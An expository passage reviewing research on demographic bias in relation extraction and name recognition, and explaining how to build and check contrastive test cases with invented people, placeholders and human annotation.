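On Wikipedia text, ReLiK missed more of women's positions and memberships than men's, but fewer of women's links to other people. A database built from its output would describe women more by their families and less by the offices they held. Stranisci and colleagues observe that the gaps mostly follow the training data, which had more than twice as many facts about positions per man as per woman.

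That explanation doesn't fit the New York Times data, where links to other people were nearly three times as common per woman as per man, yet recall on them was 0.17 lower for women. In WikiGenderBias, scores on the spouse relation were also lower for women. So extractors don't always find women's family ties more easily, and a tester can't assume that a gap in one collection will have the same sign in another.

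Some of the larger numbers may also rest on very few facts. Stranisci and colleagues left out relation types with fewer than ten examples in a dataset, but they counted both groups together. In CrossRE, where about one person in ten came from the Global South, a relation with ten examples might include only one about someone from that group. A separate minimum for each group would have been safer.

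Other evidence suggests that gaps in trained extractors depend heavily on the dataset. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025) found in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* that models for extracting biographical relations did poorly on new datasets, even in similar domains. High scores on the original dataset often meant that a model had learned that dataset's quirks.

Prompted models can also fail on different relations than trained ones. Arzt and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The version trained on the task had a recall of 0.85 for birthplaces and 0.98 for occupations. With only an instruction, recall was 0.08 and 0.41, and with five examples in the prompt it was 0.82 and 0.94. A relation with hardly any gap between groups in a trained extractor could therefore have a large one in a prompted model, because the prompted model misses so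 much more.

Newer models miss fewer facts. Zhu and colleagues gave Grok-4.1-Fast and other models the online biographies of 197 Chinese officials and the rules followed by trained research assistants. The best models' recall of career facts was 9 to 10 percentage points higher than the assistants'. But these figures are averages over all the officials, so recall could still be lower for a small group.

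### Combined groups

In the third study, Layegh and colleagues compared combinations of gender and ancestry using a method called IntersectionRE. They call a description such as "Asian women" uncovered if its share of the records, or coverage, is below a chosen minimum. An uncovered description is a maximal uncovered pattern if every description one step broader, such as "women", is covered.

The paper illustrates this with a small invented dataset and a threshold of 0.30. The totals by ancestry follow from the other figures.

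| | Asian | European | Latino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Women | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Women, at 0.20, fall below the threshold, and the only broader description is "everyone", so "women" is a maximal uncovered pattern. Asian women are uncovered too, but "women" already includes them. Latinos, at 0.25, are the other maximal uncovered pattern.

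Layegh and colleagues' diagram marks Latino men instead. Their search saves time by first checking only one broader group, in this case men, who are well covered. A later step is supposed to check the rest and reject "Latino men" because Latinos as a whole are uncovered. The mistake would matter because adding texts only about Latino men would further reduce the share of women, whereas adding texts about Latina women would help fill both gaps.

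Layegh and colleagues applied the method to two datasets with a threshold of 0.15. NYT-10 has 30,818 records about people, drawn from the New York Times, and Wiki-ZSL has 8,827, drawn from Wikipedia. In both datasets, women and all four ancestry groups other than European/Western fell short.

They then trained REBEL on each dataset and compared F1 across the ten combinations. F1 was lower for women than for men in every ancestry group on NYT-10, but higher in four of the five on Wiki-ZSL. European/Western women were the only group of women with a substantial number of records. Their F1 was 0.010 below that of European/Western men on NYT-10 and 0.037 above it on Wiki-ZSL. These results are weak evidence of a consistent gap between women and men.

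Scores for the rarer combinations were much more extreme. On Wiki-ZSL, F1 was 1.000 for Middle Eastern women and 0.444 for Asian women. But Middle Eastern women made up only 0.2% of the training records. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about four records about them, so a single error would have lowered their score a great deal.

### Attempts to close the gaps

All three studies also tried to reduce the differences, mostly by changing the training data. The simplest approach is to add a copy of each training sentence with its gendered words swapped, so that "he" becomes "she" and "actress" becomes "actor". The training data then contains each relation equally often with both sets of words. When Gaut and colleagues tried this, both measures got worse, with F1 falling from 0.886 to 0.866 and the Disparity Score rising from 0.016 to 0.026. They also tried hiding names and removing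 gender associations from the numerical representations of words. They concluded that existing repairs harmed extraction, which they attribute to the models' heavy reliance on surface cues.

Balancing the numbers of women and men in the training data did reduce the Disparity Score, to 0.010, but F1 fell to 0.860. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much accuracy a tester would give up for a smaller gap. The same study's Performance Parity Score combines the two measures by subtracting the Disparity Score from the average F1. The original model scores highest, at 0.870, compared with 0.850 after balancing and 0.840 after swapping words. But nothing justifies treating a point of F1 as equal in value to a point of disparity. The Disparity Scores are also so close to what chance would produce that the changes in them are weak evidence either way.

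Stranisci and colleagues balanced a much larger dataset, SREDFM. They kept all the triples that involved a woman and added triples about men until the numbers matched, which left about a third of the original data. F1 on SREDFM fell from 71.1 to 64.8. After further training on the smaller datasets, F1 was slightly higher with balancing than without, at 52.1 on CrossRE and 89.8 on NYT.

Balancing by gender had the side effect of increasing the measured bias against people from the Global South on CrossRE and NYT. Stranisci and colleagues took a group's share of the people in the extractor's false triples and subtracted its share of the people in the test data. They treat a negative result as a bias against the group. For women, balancing moved the result closer to zero on all three datasets, for example from −5.8 to −4.4 percentage points on CrossRE. For people from the Global South, it went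 from −6.7 to −9.9 on CrossRE and from −1.6 to −5.9 on NYT.

Stranisci and colleagues suggest that this happened because removing triples about men also reduced the share of Southerners in the training data, from 18.9% to 16.9%. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same change improved the figure for Southerners on SREDFM itself, from −1.7 to −0.3. The measure is also an odd way to detect a deficit, because a group that appears less often in false triples has fewer invented facts in the database, which is hardly a harm by itself. Comparing recall before and after balancing would show more directly whether Southerners lost anything. Still, the result is a good reason to check every group after a fix aimed at one.

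Layegh and colleagues added new sentences instead of removing old ones. An optimisation program worked out the smallest number of records that would bring each uncovered group up to the threshold while keeping the sexes reasonably balanced within each ancestry. GPT-4 then wrote a sentence for each record from facts in Wikidata and Wikipedia. The results look impressive:

| | Overall F1 | Disparity Score | Performance Parity Score |
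|---|---|---|---|
| NYT-10, original | 0.782 | 0.226 | 0.533 |
| NYT-10, copies of existing records added | 0.642 | 0.272 | 0.399 |
| NYT-10, synthetic sentences added | 0.845 | 0.080 | 0.838 |
| Wiki-ZSL, original | 0.745 | 0.186 | 0.589 |
| Wiki-ZSL, synthetic sentences added | 0.772 | 0.113 | 0.706 |

The Disparity Score here compares all pairs of the ten combinations. On NYT-10, it improved entirely because of the very few records about African women, whose F1 rose from 0.000 to 1.000. The rise in overall F1 is also puzzling, because F1 for European/Western men, who account for 62% of the records, fell from 0.805 to 0.755. If the test set has the same mix as the full dataset, the group scores imply that overall F1 fell from about 0.824 to 0.815.

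Wiki-ZSL provides better evidence. Without the tiny groups of women, the average difference among the five groups of men fell from 0.102 to 0.038, mainly because F1 for African men rose from 0.600 to 0.737. That group probably had about 40 test records, so the gain could be real, but a larger test is needed to confirm it. With the synthetic sentences, F1 fell for four of the ten combinations, including European/Western women.

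The method also needed far more synthetic text than the paper's phrase "minimal augmentation overhead" suggests. The plan did not require more records about European/Western men, yet their share of NYT-10 fell from 61.7% to 32.4%, so the dataset must have nearly doubled, with synthetic sentences making up almost half of it. The share of European/Western women, the largest group of women, also fell, from 9.4% to 4.9%, although the method was meant to help women.

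Some of the new sentences may also train the extractor to output facts that the text doesn't state. The paper's example is meant to express the triple (Nelson Mandela, place of birth, South Africa), but the sentence mentions only Mandela's early life in rural South Africa, not where he was born. The method filters sentences with ClaimBuster, a program that scores how much a sentence looks like a factual claim worth checking. That score can't establish whether the sentence supports the triple. An extractor trained on such examples could learn to return a birthplace whenever a text mentions someone's childhood.

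### Why a gap does not show a reaction to gender

A recall gap does not by itself show that the extractor responds to women's names or pronouns, because the texts about men and women also differ in other ways, as Gaut and colleagues concede. Even the same event can appear in a different context. Sun and Peng (2021) point out in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married* that Wikipedia described the marriage of the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers, who eloped in 1930, under "Career" in her article and under "Personal Life" in his.

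Sun and Peng also ran both kinds of test on the same system, which is rare. The system detects events such as weddings and elections. On career descriptions, its recall was lower for women (87.1%) than for men (89.8%), but its precision was higher (95.3% against 93.4%), so F1 was almost equal. They then took sentences in which the system had found an event, inserted 50 female and 50 male first names in turn, and changed the pronouns to match. Performance was mostly the same for female and male names.

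The recall gap therefore probably had more to do with the rest of the text than with names and pronouns. But this check started only from sentences the program had already handled correctly, so it would have excluded any sentence where a woman's name caused the program to miss an event in the original text.

Writing style can produce a gap of this size without any reaction to gender. Suppose an extractor finds 95% of the facts that a text states plainly and 65% of those it expresses indirectly, whoever they are about. If 80% of the facts about men are plain but only 60% of those about women, overall recall is

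Men: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89

Women: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83

The gap is 0.06, about the same as the spouse gap in WikiGenderBias. The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem also affects language models. *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that these models often do poorly on information a text only implies, and tests whether further training on implicit biographies helps.

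The model in this example still misses more of the women's records, and a directory of experts that omits these women does the same damage whatever the cause. But the right fix depends on the cause, and here hiding names would not help, while training on more indirect sentences might close most of the gap.

A tester can check for such explanations by comparing like with like. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend reweighting the results for the whole population until they match one group on a chosen feature, then comparing the two scores:

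T = score for the group − reweighted score for everyone

In the example, the feature is whether the text states a fact plainly. Once the whole collection has the same mix of plainly and indirectly stated facts as the texts about women, its recall is also 0.83, so T is zero and writing style explains the gap. If T were still negative, the extractor would be doing worse on the texts about women than that mix predicts.

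Pfohl and colleagues argue that even the best possible model will usually score differently across groups if the groups' data differ. They are discussing predictions, such as whether someone earns over $50,000, where the available information leaves the answer uncertain. Their argument is weaker for extraction. If the gold annotation contains only what a text supports, a perfect extractor would have a recall of 1 for every group. An indirect sentence may be harder to process, but it still contains the answer, so a gap caused by style is an error that a better extractor could fix.

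Reweighting also depends on choosing the right feature, and it can make a gap that the developers caused look like a result of differences between the texts. Suppose an extractor does badly on indirect sentences because its training data contained few texts about women, where such sentences are more common. T would still be zero, although better training data would have prevented the gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a model that fits some kinds of data poorly from data that are inherently difficult.

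## Building the contrastive test cases

Contrastive test cases remove the differences between real texts only if the edit changes the marker and nothing else that could affect the extractor's output. A careless edit can leave a wrong pronoun, contradict a later sentence or make a gold triple false, and the resulting errors will look like bias.

### The procedure

A tester can build the cases in eight steps:

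1. Sample seed texts from the material the extractor will process, such as discharge notes or local news.
2. Annotate each seed text with its gold triples.
3. Mark every mention of the person, including pronouns, titles and nouns such as "widow" or "chairman".
4. Choose the marker to vary and its replacements.
5. Write the variants.
6. Correct the grammar and pronouns.
7. Make the same changes in the gold annotation.
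8. Ask people to check that each variant is plausible and still supports the right facts.

To avoid the blind spot in Sun and Peng's name-swapping check, the tester should choose the seed texts before running the extractor on them. Picking texts because they are easy to edit also distorts the sample. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 snippets that people had rewritten to change someone's gender, ethnicity or age. They looked for suitable snippets by measuring how many names and demographic words each text contained relative to its length. That was reasonable for training a rewriting program, but a test sample chosen this way would contain too many texts packed with names.

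Programs that swap words from a list often get pronouns wrong, because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". In an example from Qian and colleagues, a woman bends over "to kiss her friends cheek". The program AugLy turned this into "kiss him friends cheek", and TextFlint, another program, changed nothing. These mistakes mostly occur when a program turns women into men, since "his" nearly always becomes "her". A crude program will therefore damage more texts in that direction, and an extractor that fails on the damaged sentences will seem biased against men. Human editors also miss things. One changed a narrator's age from eleven to eighteen but left in a comparison with "most boys my age".

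Placeholders are a simple way to keep the text and the gold annotation consistent. The tester writes PERSON and BIRTHPLACE in both, and a program fills them in from the same list. Qian and colleagues took a similar precaution with question-answering data, where a new name in the question also had to appear in the answer.

### One sentence and its variants

Take this invented sentence: "Ada Obi was born in Lagos and works as an engineer at Brackwell Pumps, a company based in Leeds, where she lives in a rented flat." With a schema that covers birthplaces, jobs, employers, company headquarters and homes, it has five gold triples:

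- (Ada Obi, place of birth, Lagos)
- (Ada Obi, occupation, engineer)
- (Ada Obi, employer, Brackwell Pumps)
- (Brackwell Pumps, headquarters, Leeds)
- (Ada Obi, residence, Leeds)

The schema has no relation for the type of housing, so the rented flat produces no triple.

| Edit | Triples that must stay the same | Triples that must change |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" to "Adam", "she" to "he" | All five, with the new name as subject | None |
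| "Lagos" to "Bristol" | Occupation, employer, headquarters, residence | Place of birth |
| "a rented flat" to "a hostel" | All five | None |
| "engineer" to "cleaner" | Place of birth, employer, headquarters, residence | Occupation |
| "Leeds" to "Accra" | Place of birth, occupation, employer | Headquarters and residence |

The gender edit changes both the first name and the pronoun, and the tester may want to know which one matters. If both versions call the person "A. Obi", only the pronoun differs.

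The birthplace edit provides two results. The four unchanged triples show whether being born in Lagos affects what the extractor returns about someone's job and home. The birthplace triple shows whether the extractor handles "Lagos" as well as "Bristol", which could depend on how easily it links each name to the right city. The tester should report these results separately, and do the same for "engineer" and "cleaner". An extractor that often drops low-status jobs would be harmful, but a missing "cleaner" triple might also be partly due to the word itself.

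The hostel edit doesn't change the gold annotation, but it makes the sentence less likely, because few engineers live in hostels. If the output changes, the extractor may have reacted to the unusual combination rather than to the sign of poverty. A seed text about a warehouse worker would be plausible with either kind of housing.

The last edit works only because Brackwell Pumps is invented. Suppose the seed text came from a newspaper and the employer was Asda, a real supermarket chain based in Leeds. Changing "Leeds" to "Accra" would put Asda's headquarters in Ghana. A model that has learned where Asda is based might return Leeds or leave the triple out, and the test would count this as an effect of moving Ada Obi to Accra. Changing only the residence would leave Obi living in Accra and working for a company in Leeds. It is better to discard the seed text, or to change a place that no other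 fact depends on.

Gender edits can break a case in similar ways. Changing "the first woman to run the company" to "the first man" makes a very different claim. A girls' school, a pregnancy or a term such as "actress" also needs attention. Marriages are especially awkward. If Ada Obi becomes Adam but is still married to Tunde Bello, the variant describes a same-sex couple and so changes a second marker. This happened when Qian and colleagues turned Queen Victoria into "King Victor" and their rewriting program left Albert as "his husband". Changing Tunde to a woman avoids the problem but edits two people. A tester who needs spouse triples could instead give the partner a name that suits either sex.

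### Substituting, inserting and removing markers

All the edits so far replace one marker with another. This is usually the best method because both versions are about the same length and have the same grammar.

Inserting a marker changes the sentence more. Business reporters rarely mention an engineer's race, so "Ada Obi, a Black woman, works as an engineer at Brackwell Pumps" suggests that her race matters to the story. The marker also separates the subject from the verb. If the extractor now misses the employer, the cause may be the group mentioned or the unusual wording. A version with "a White woman" has the same length and grammar, but it may be even more unusual, because writers probably mention that someone is White even less often.

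Comparing several inserted labels with each other solves part of the problem, because every version has a label and so the mere presence of one can't explain a difference between them. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested career advice from language models by putting a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each request. It used all eight combinations of two ages, two genders and two origins, and kept the rest of the request fixed. But news reports and medical notes seldom introduce people this way, so the results may not apply to the texts an extractor will process.

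Removing a marker shows whether its presence matters, but the version without it is not necessarily neutral. A model may assume that a person is a man when the text doesn't specify gender, as human readers seem to do with ambiguous names. Comparing "a female engineer" with "an engineer" could then amount to comparing a woman with a presumed man. Removal can also lose part of the original meaning. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) includes a question about whether accepting one's "homosexuality" is a lifestyle choice, which a language model rewrote with "love" instead, producing a fluent question about something else.

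### Explicit labels and indirect signs

An explicit label such as "immigrant" leaves little doubt about a person's group. Indirect signs, such as hobbies, schools, languages and housing, are much more common in ordinary text, but they are ambiguous and usually convey other information about the person.

The most careful recent design for indirect signs comes from *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study of hiring in Singapore. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 résumés to match real job advertisements. Each résumé had slots for languages, school or college activities, volunteering and hobbies. They then wrote five sets of entries for men and five for women in each of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). One set for a Chinese man lists English and Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer electronics repair and building computers. One for a Malay woman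 lists English and Malay, Malay dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings. Including the original résumés, this produced 4,100 documents.

Tan and colleagues used the original résumés, which had no such section, as the baseline because almost any real hobby or language suggests some group. But every variant differs from the baseline by a whole section, so comparing the groups with each other is safer than comparing any of them with the baseline.

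To find out which entries signalled ethnicity and which signalled gender, the researchers asked models to guess both for each candidate as they removed one category of entries at a time, always leaving languages until last. With languages alone, Gemini 3 Flash guessed ethnicity almost perfectly (F1 of about 0.97), and with no markers F1 fell to 0.13. Guessing gender depended on the other categories. F1 was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities included, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too. These results show that languages are enough to identify ethnicity. Other entries may be enough too, since volunteering at a mosque or reading Tamil poetry would presumably be a strong clue, but the models never saw them without languages. Testing each category by itself would show how much it reveals.

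An indirect sign such as membership of a robotics club may indicate technical skill as well as gender, so Tan and colleagues made another set of résumés that differed only in the languages line. But in their published lists, every Caucasian set has three languages and nearly all the others have two, so a model might simply favour people who speak more languages.

Languages and schools, like housing and occupation, may be facts to extract. A school's name can also combine two markers, as "St Mary's School for Girls" does with gender and religion. The simplest solution is to use markers that the schema doesn't include.

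Places often signal wealth as well as region. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate 2,000 places around the world on subjective topics such as the residents' intelligence and work ethic. These were "decision models", which assign probabilities to a list of possible answers instead of writing text. The researchers identified places by coordinates, by address, or by both along with nearby places. All six models gave lower ratings to places with worse living conditions, measured by infant mortality. Replacing Lagos with London therefore changes both the region and the apparent wealth. To separate the two, a tester could also compare Ikoyi, a rich district of Lagos, with Ajegunle, a poor one.

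### Famous people and invented ones

Famous people make bad seeds because a language model may already know the facts that it is supposed to find in the text. Suppose a seed text describes Marie Curie, and the variant describes an invented man called Martin Curie. The extractor reads 85% of the facts correctly in both versions. But for Marie Curie, it can also supply from memory 60% of the facts it failed to read. Its recall is then

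Marie Curie: 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.94

Martin Curie: 0.85

The test would report a difference of 0.09 in favour of women, although the extractor doesn't respond to gender at all.

*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested whether models identify names in news text by recalling which label belongs to which name. One experiment replaced labels such as "LOC" (for locations) with arbitrary symbols, and another measured how well models did without training for the task. The study concludes that models do not rely on memorised labels. This is only partly reassuring, because knowing that Warsaw is a place is different from knowing that Marie Curie was born there. Relying on names instead of the sentence is also a recognised problem in relation extraction, called entity bias, and *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (2025) proposes one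 way to reduce it.

If the people are invented, the model has no memorized facts about them. The tester should search for each combination of name, job and city to make sure it doesn't match anyone real, and should usually invent the employer too. Using invented people makes the test less realistic, because it leaves out many of the careers that appear most often in news archives and encyclopedias. An invented person can't have won a real Nobel Prize or served as a real country's president without contradicting what the model learned in training.

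A good compromise is to start with real texts about little-known people and replace the identifying details in every version. The wording stays close to that of the texts the model will be used on, and no version has the advantage of being the unaltered original.

### Templates, edited texts and model-written cases

| Source of the text | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | Exact control over the facts | Few ways of stating them |
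| Edited real texts | Wording from the intended use | Missed references and facts about real people |
| Text written by a model | Many wordings at little cost | Added facts and the model's own stereotypes |

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "PERSON works as an OCCUPATION at EMPLOYER". The words that fill the slots determine the gold annotation. A tester can produce thousands of sentences this way, but they may all test the same few words.

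In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier bias tests, keeping roughly the same meaning, and tested them on versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. When the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias than the original had. Twelve of those changes were only between a statistically significant difference and an insignificant one, which can result from a very small shift, and the other reversed the direction of the bias.

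Other tasks showed larger changes. In one, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was "neutral". Seshadri and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between female and male versions, which moved from −0.114 to 0.175 when they switched from the active to the passive voice. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men when the template used "is", 67% when it used "was", and 6% when it used "can be described as".

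Current models may be less sensitive to wording. Wongso and colleagues used a check based on this work and found minimal evidence that models were tuned to the wording of existing templates. Neither study tested extraction, though, and guarding against the problem takes little effort. The tester can state each fact in several ways, such as "works as an engineer at Brackwell Pumps" and "joined Brackwell Pumps as an engineer", and check whether the marker effect holds across them.

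Some projects generate variety automatically. Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, start with 15 templates and fill them with attributes such as religion, occupation and income to make 3,000 sentences. They then apply three techniques from software testing:

- Equivalence partitioning divides each attribute into classes, such as different ethnic groups, and takes examples from each.
- Mutation strengthens, negates or replaces a detail, for example by changing "financial hardship" to "severe financial hardship".
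- Boundary value analysis uses extremes, such as a beginner and a senior engineer, or no children and many children.

This produced 37,000 sentences, of which they used the first 7,000. A random sample would have been better, since the first 7,000 may overrepresent the earlier templates. Another set of rules turns each sentence into a pair.

GenFair's sentences are more varied than plain templates but less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 291, compared with 116 for the templates and 6,722 for sentences from a rival system that uses grammar rules. GenFair detected more faults, which are pairs whose answers differ in tone when they should match. For GPT-4, its fault detection rate was 73%, compared with 54% for templates.

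GenFair's pairs often differ in more than the marker, so a higher fault rate doesn't make them better test cases. The paper's example of replacing one attribute turns a female beginner engineer in "severe financial hardship" into a male senior engineer in "financial hardship", which changes gender, seniority and the degree of hardship together. Another rule turns a male nurse who "is recognized" for good care into a female nurse who "is not recognized", yet requires the same tone in the answer. In an extraction test, a model would correctly extract an award triple from the first version but not the second. GenFair's techniques could still help a tester find neglected combinations of groups, but each pair should then differ in only one marker.

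Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a language model for most of the writing. Their system, CAFFE, starts with 1,508 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, an existing collection of stereotypes. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. Two of the researchers checked and corrected the results in five one-hour meetings, which leaves about 12 seconds per entry unless they also worked outside the meetings.

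GPT-4o mini then wrote pairs of prompts from each entry, such as a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and the same question about straight men. Parziale and colleagues decided how many pairs to use by measuring the variety of the vocabulary as entropy per word. They planned to stop once this rose by less than 0.02 bits for three prompts in a row, and settled on 12 pairs per entry. But the printed formula divides entropy by the number of words, so its value falls as prompts accumulate, and the rule would stop after about four. The 12 probably comes from a different calculation. Varied vocabulary is also a weak criterion for an extraction test, which needs variety in how the text states each fact.

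CAFFE's prompts have no single right answer, and the answers for gay and straight men could reasonably differ. An extraction test needs known correct answers, so the tester can write the gold triples for an invented person first and then ask a model for a passage that states exactly those facts. Editing the marker in that one passage is safer than requesting separate passages about a woman and a man, because the model might write that he "leads" a team and she "supports" it. The extractor would then be reacting to a difference that the writing model had introduced. If possible, the passages should come from a model in a different family from the one being tested, because a model may process text in its own style more easily. CAFFE used GPT-4o mini both to write prompts and as one of the three models under test.

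### Checking the variants

Researchers disagree about what makes a good variant. According to *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, many methods aim for the smallest possible edit, some require only correct grammar, and others also require the text to make sense. Some use automatic scores to check the text, while others use human raters. Variants for an extraction test must meet all of these criteria and also support the right facts, which a fluency score can't check.

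The best check is to give each variant to an annotator who hasn't seen the seed text or its gold triples. The annotator extracts the facts, says which group the person seems to belong to, and rates how natural the text sounds. If the annotator's triples differ from the expected ones, the tester should repair or discard the case. No annotator should see two versions of the same text, since remembering the first would affect how they annotate the second.

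*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) shows why readability needs its own check. Annotators compared original texts with versions in which a program had changed the person's gender. The edits changed the gender that annotators perceived, but for two of the editing methods, annotators found the originals significantly more readable than the versions that turned a woman into a man. If an extractor did worse on those male versions, the awkward writing could be the reason. The tester can reduce this problem by starting with equal numbers of texts about women and men and editing in both directions. Neutral controls, which are edits of the same size with no group information, help measure any remaining effect of the editing.

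High agreement between editors can be misleading because most words in a rewritten text are copied from the original. Qian and colleagues report that their editors agreed on about 95% of words, but agreement on the words that editors had to change would be more informative. They also had four experts audit 300 of the snippets, and the experts judged the quality to be relatively high.

People who check the test cases should know the groups concerned. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues recruited 32 working professionals, who rated 88.8% of the résumés as realistic and identified nearly all the intended genders and ethnicities once they had seen every marker. But 29 of the 32 were Chinese and only one was Malay, so they could confirm that the markers were recognisable but were less able to judge whether the Malay and Indian markers seemed natural to people from those groups.

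Using a model instead of human annotators can build unequal errors into the test. Felkner and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract stereotypes from survey answers by LGBTQ+ and Jewish respondents, a task that human annotators had already done. Only 38% of its extractions from the LGBTQ+ survey were correct as written, and another 22% needed only grammatical changes. The extracted stereotype wasn't in the answer in 31% of cases for the LGBTQ+ survey and nearly 20% for the Jewish survey.

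The errors also varied by group. For gay respondents, 57% of extractions were correct as written, compared with 35% for lesbian respondents and 13% for asexual respondents. In 29% of extractions for lesbian respondents, the model reversed what the answer described. Many of these women had reported being catcalled or sexually objectified, and the model turned this into statements such as "Lesbians catcall others". The percentages for lesbian respondents are all multiples of one in 17, so the 29% may represent only five of 17 extractions. The differences between small groups are therefore uncertain, but the reversals are clear mistakes.

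For each survey, Felkner and colleagues then built one bias test from the human extractions and another from the model extractions, and ran both on the same 20 language models. If the two versions measured the same thing, their scores should have risen and fallen together. For the Jewish survey, the human version's scores accounted for 73% of the variation in the model version's scores (R² = 0.73). The figure was 14% for the LGBTQ+ survey and zero for the part of it about lesbians.

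GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But high average accuracy isn't enough to justify using a model as an annotator, because facts that both it and the extractor miss won't be counted as errors. A tester who uses a model to annotate or check cases should compare it with human annotators on a sample from every group.

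## Using personal names as markers

Most tests of bias in language systems use personal names, usually first names, as the marker. A name fits almost any sentence about a person, so a tester can change "Ada" to "Emily" in a biography or a discharge note without adding a word. Names also stand out less than inserted labels such as "a Black woman".

Mishra, He and Belli (2020) point out in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that recognising names is often the first step in building a knowledge base. If an extractor misses a name at this step, the database will lack every triple about that person. Suppose an extractor returns 95% of the facts about people whose names it recognises. If it recognises 98% of the names in one group and 88% in another, its recall is about 93% for the first group and 84% for the second.

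Much of the evidence comes from de-identification, which removes names and other identifying details from records before anyone shares them. If the software misses a name, it exposes the patient's identity, while the same mistake in extraction would leave the patient out of the database.

### Which names older tools missed

In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019) tested five name-recognition models by putting the first names in US baby-name records from 1880 to 2018 into nine short templates. When they weighted each name by the number of babies who received it, the models missed a larger share of girls than boys. For example, 12,940 American girls were named Charlotte in 2018, but one model, Flair, labelled Charlotte as a place even in the sentence "Charlotte is a person".

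Mehrabi and colleagues point to the training data. Girls' names make up 62% of the different names in the birth records, but only 42% of those in two standard training collections. Some of the gap may also come from a fashion for giving girls place names. The five most common girls' names that Flair missed in 2018 were Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora, all of which are also cities.

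Mishra and colleagues tested race and gender together, using 123 names in eight groups: women and men with typically Black, White, Hispanic or Muslim names. One model used word representations that its developers had adjusted to reduce bias, but it still recognised 96% of mentions of the White women's names and only 70% of the Black women's. The training dataset for several of the models contained 148 mentions of the listed White men's names and none of the Black women's.

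The study also included a nonsense name, "Syedtiastephen", as a neutral control. A model called ELMo, which builds its representation of a word from the letters, recognised this name 93% of the time, more often than the average for any of the eight groups. A model can therefore do worse on a familiar name if it learned the name as something else. ELMo did worst on Jana, Santiago and Salma, and often labelled them as places.

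Commercial tools had similar problems. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, put first names into 32 templates from customer-service chats and tested products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft that mask personal data. Google's product missed 51% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 19% of White names, although the two lists contained names of similar frequency. In a separate set of New York baby names, it missed 63% of Black girls' names and 25% of White boys' names. But the tools didn't all do worse on the same groups. On another frequency-matched set, Microsoft's tool missed 30% of Black names and 20% of White names, while Amazon's missed 20% and 21%.

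*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments on realistic documents. It tested nine de-identification tools on 16,000 notes, which were created by inserting names into 100 templates made from hospital discharge records. The names came from 16 sets that varied by gender, race, popularity and decade, each with 20 first names and 20 surnames.

Xiao and colleagues measured bias as the average absolute difference between each group's recall and the recall for all groups together. By this measure, gaps by popularity were larger than gaps by gender for all nine tools, and gaps by race were larger than gaps by gender for eight. NeuroNER, a tool trained on clinical notes, scored 0.001 for gender, 0.026 for popularity and 0.045 for race. With groups of equal size, the gap between the best and worst group must be at least twice this average, so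 NeuroNER's recall differed by at least 0.09 between two of the racial groups. The ninth tool, Philter, showed no gap by race or gender, but only 23% of what it flagged as names were names.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the tools recognised the rarest White names more often than moderately common Asian names. This comparison is flawed because they chose the rare names from those given to exactly five babies of one sex in the 2000s. The women's list therefore includes Glenn, Lyle and Heath, and the men's includes Nicki and Marti. These names are rare for that sex but familiar overall, which probably made them easier to recognise than truly rare names. They also suggest the wrong gender, so they may have made the gender gap look smaller than it was.

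### How large language models compare

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. To make the task hard, they put these names into short texts that could be about a person or a thing. In "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", for example, the surname Adomite could be mistaken for the mineral adamite.

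With one exception, the 12 language models that Pham and colleagues tested found nearly all of the most popular American first names in the test texts, but far fewer of the ambiguous names. GPT-5's recall was 0.97 on the popular names and 0.72 on the ambiguous ones, and it found only 12% of the names that resemble minerals. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which they tested later, had a recall of 0.92 to 0.93 on the ambiguous names and were nearly perfect on the popular ones.

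These results don't measure a gap between demographic groups, because Pham and colleagues did not break them down by gender or ethnicity. Some of the errors are also debatable. If a text fits both a person and a mineral, a careful reader may not know which is right. In a sample of names that models often got wrong, 204 volunteers recognised only 66%. A fairness test should include enough context to show that the name refers to a person, for example "Adomite, an engineer, lives in Leeds".

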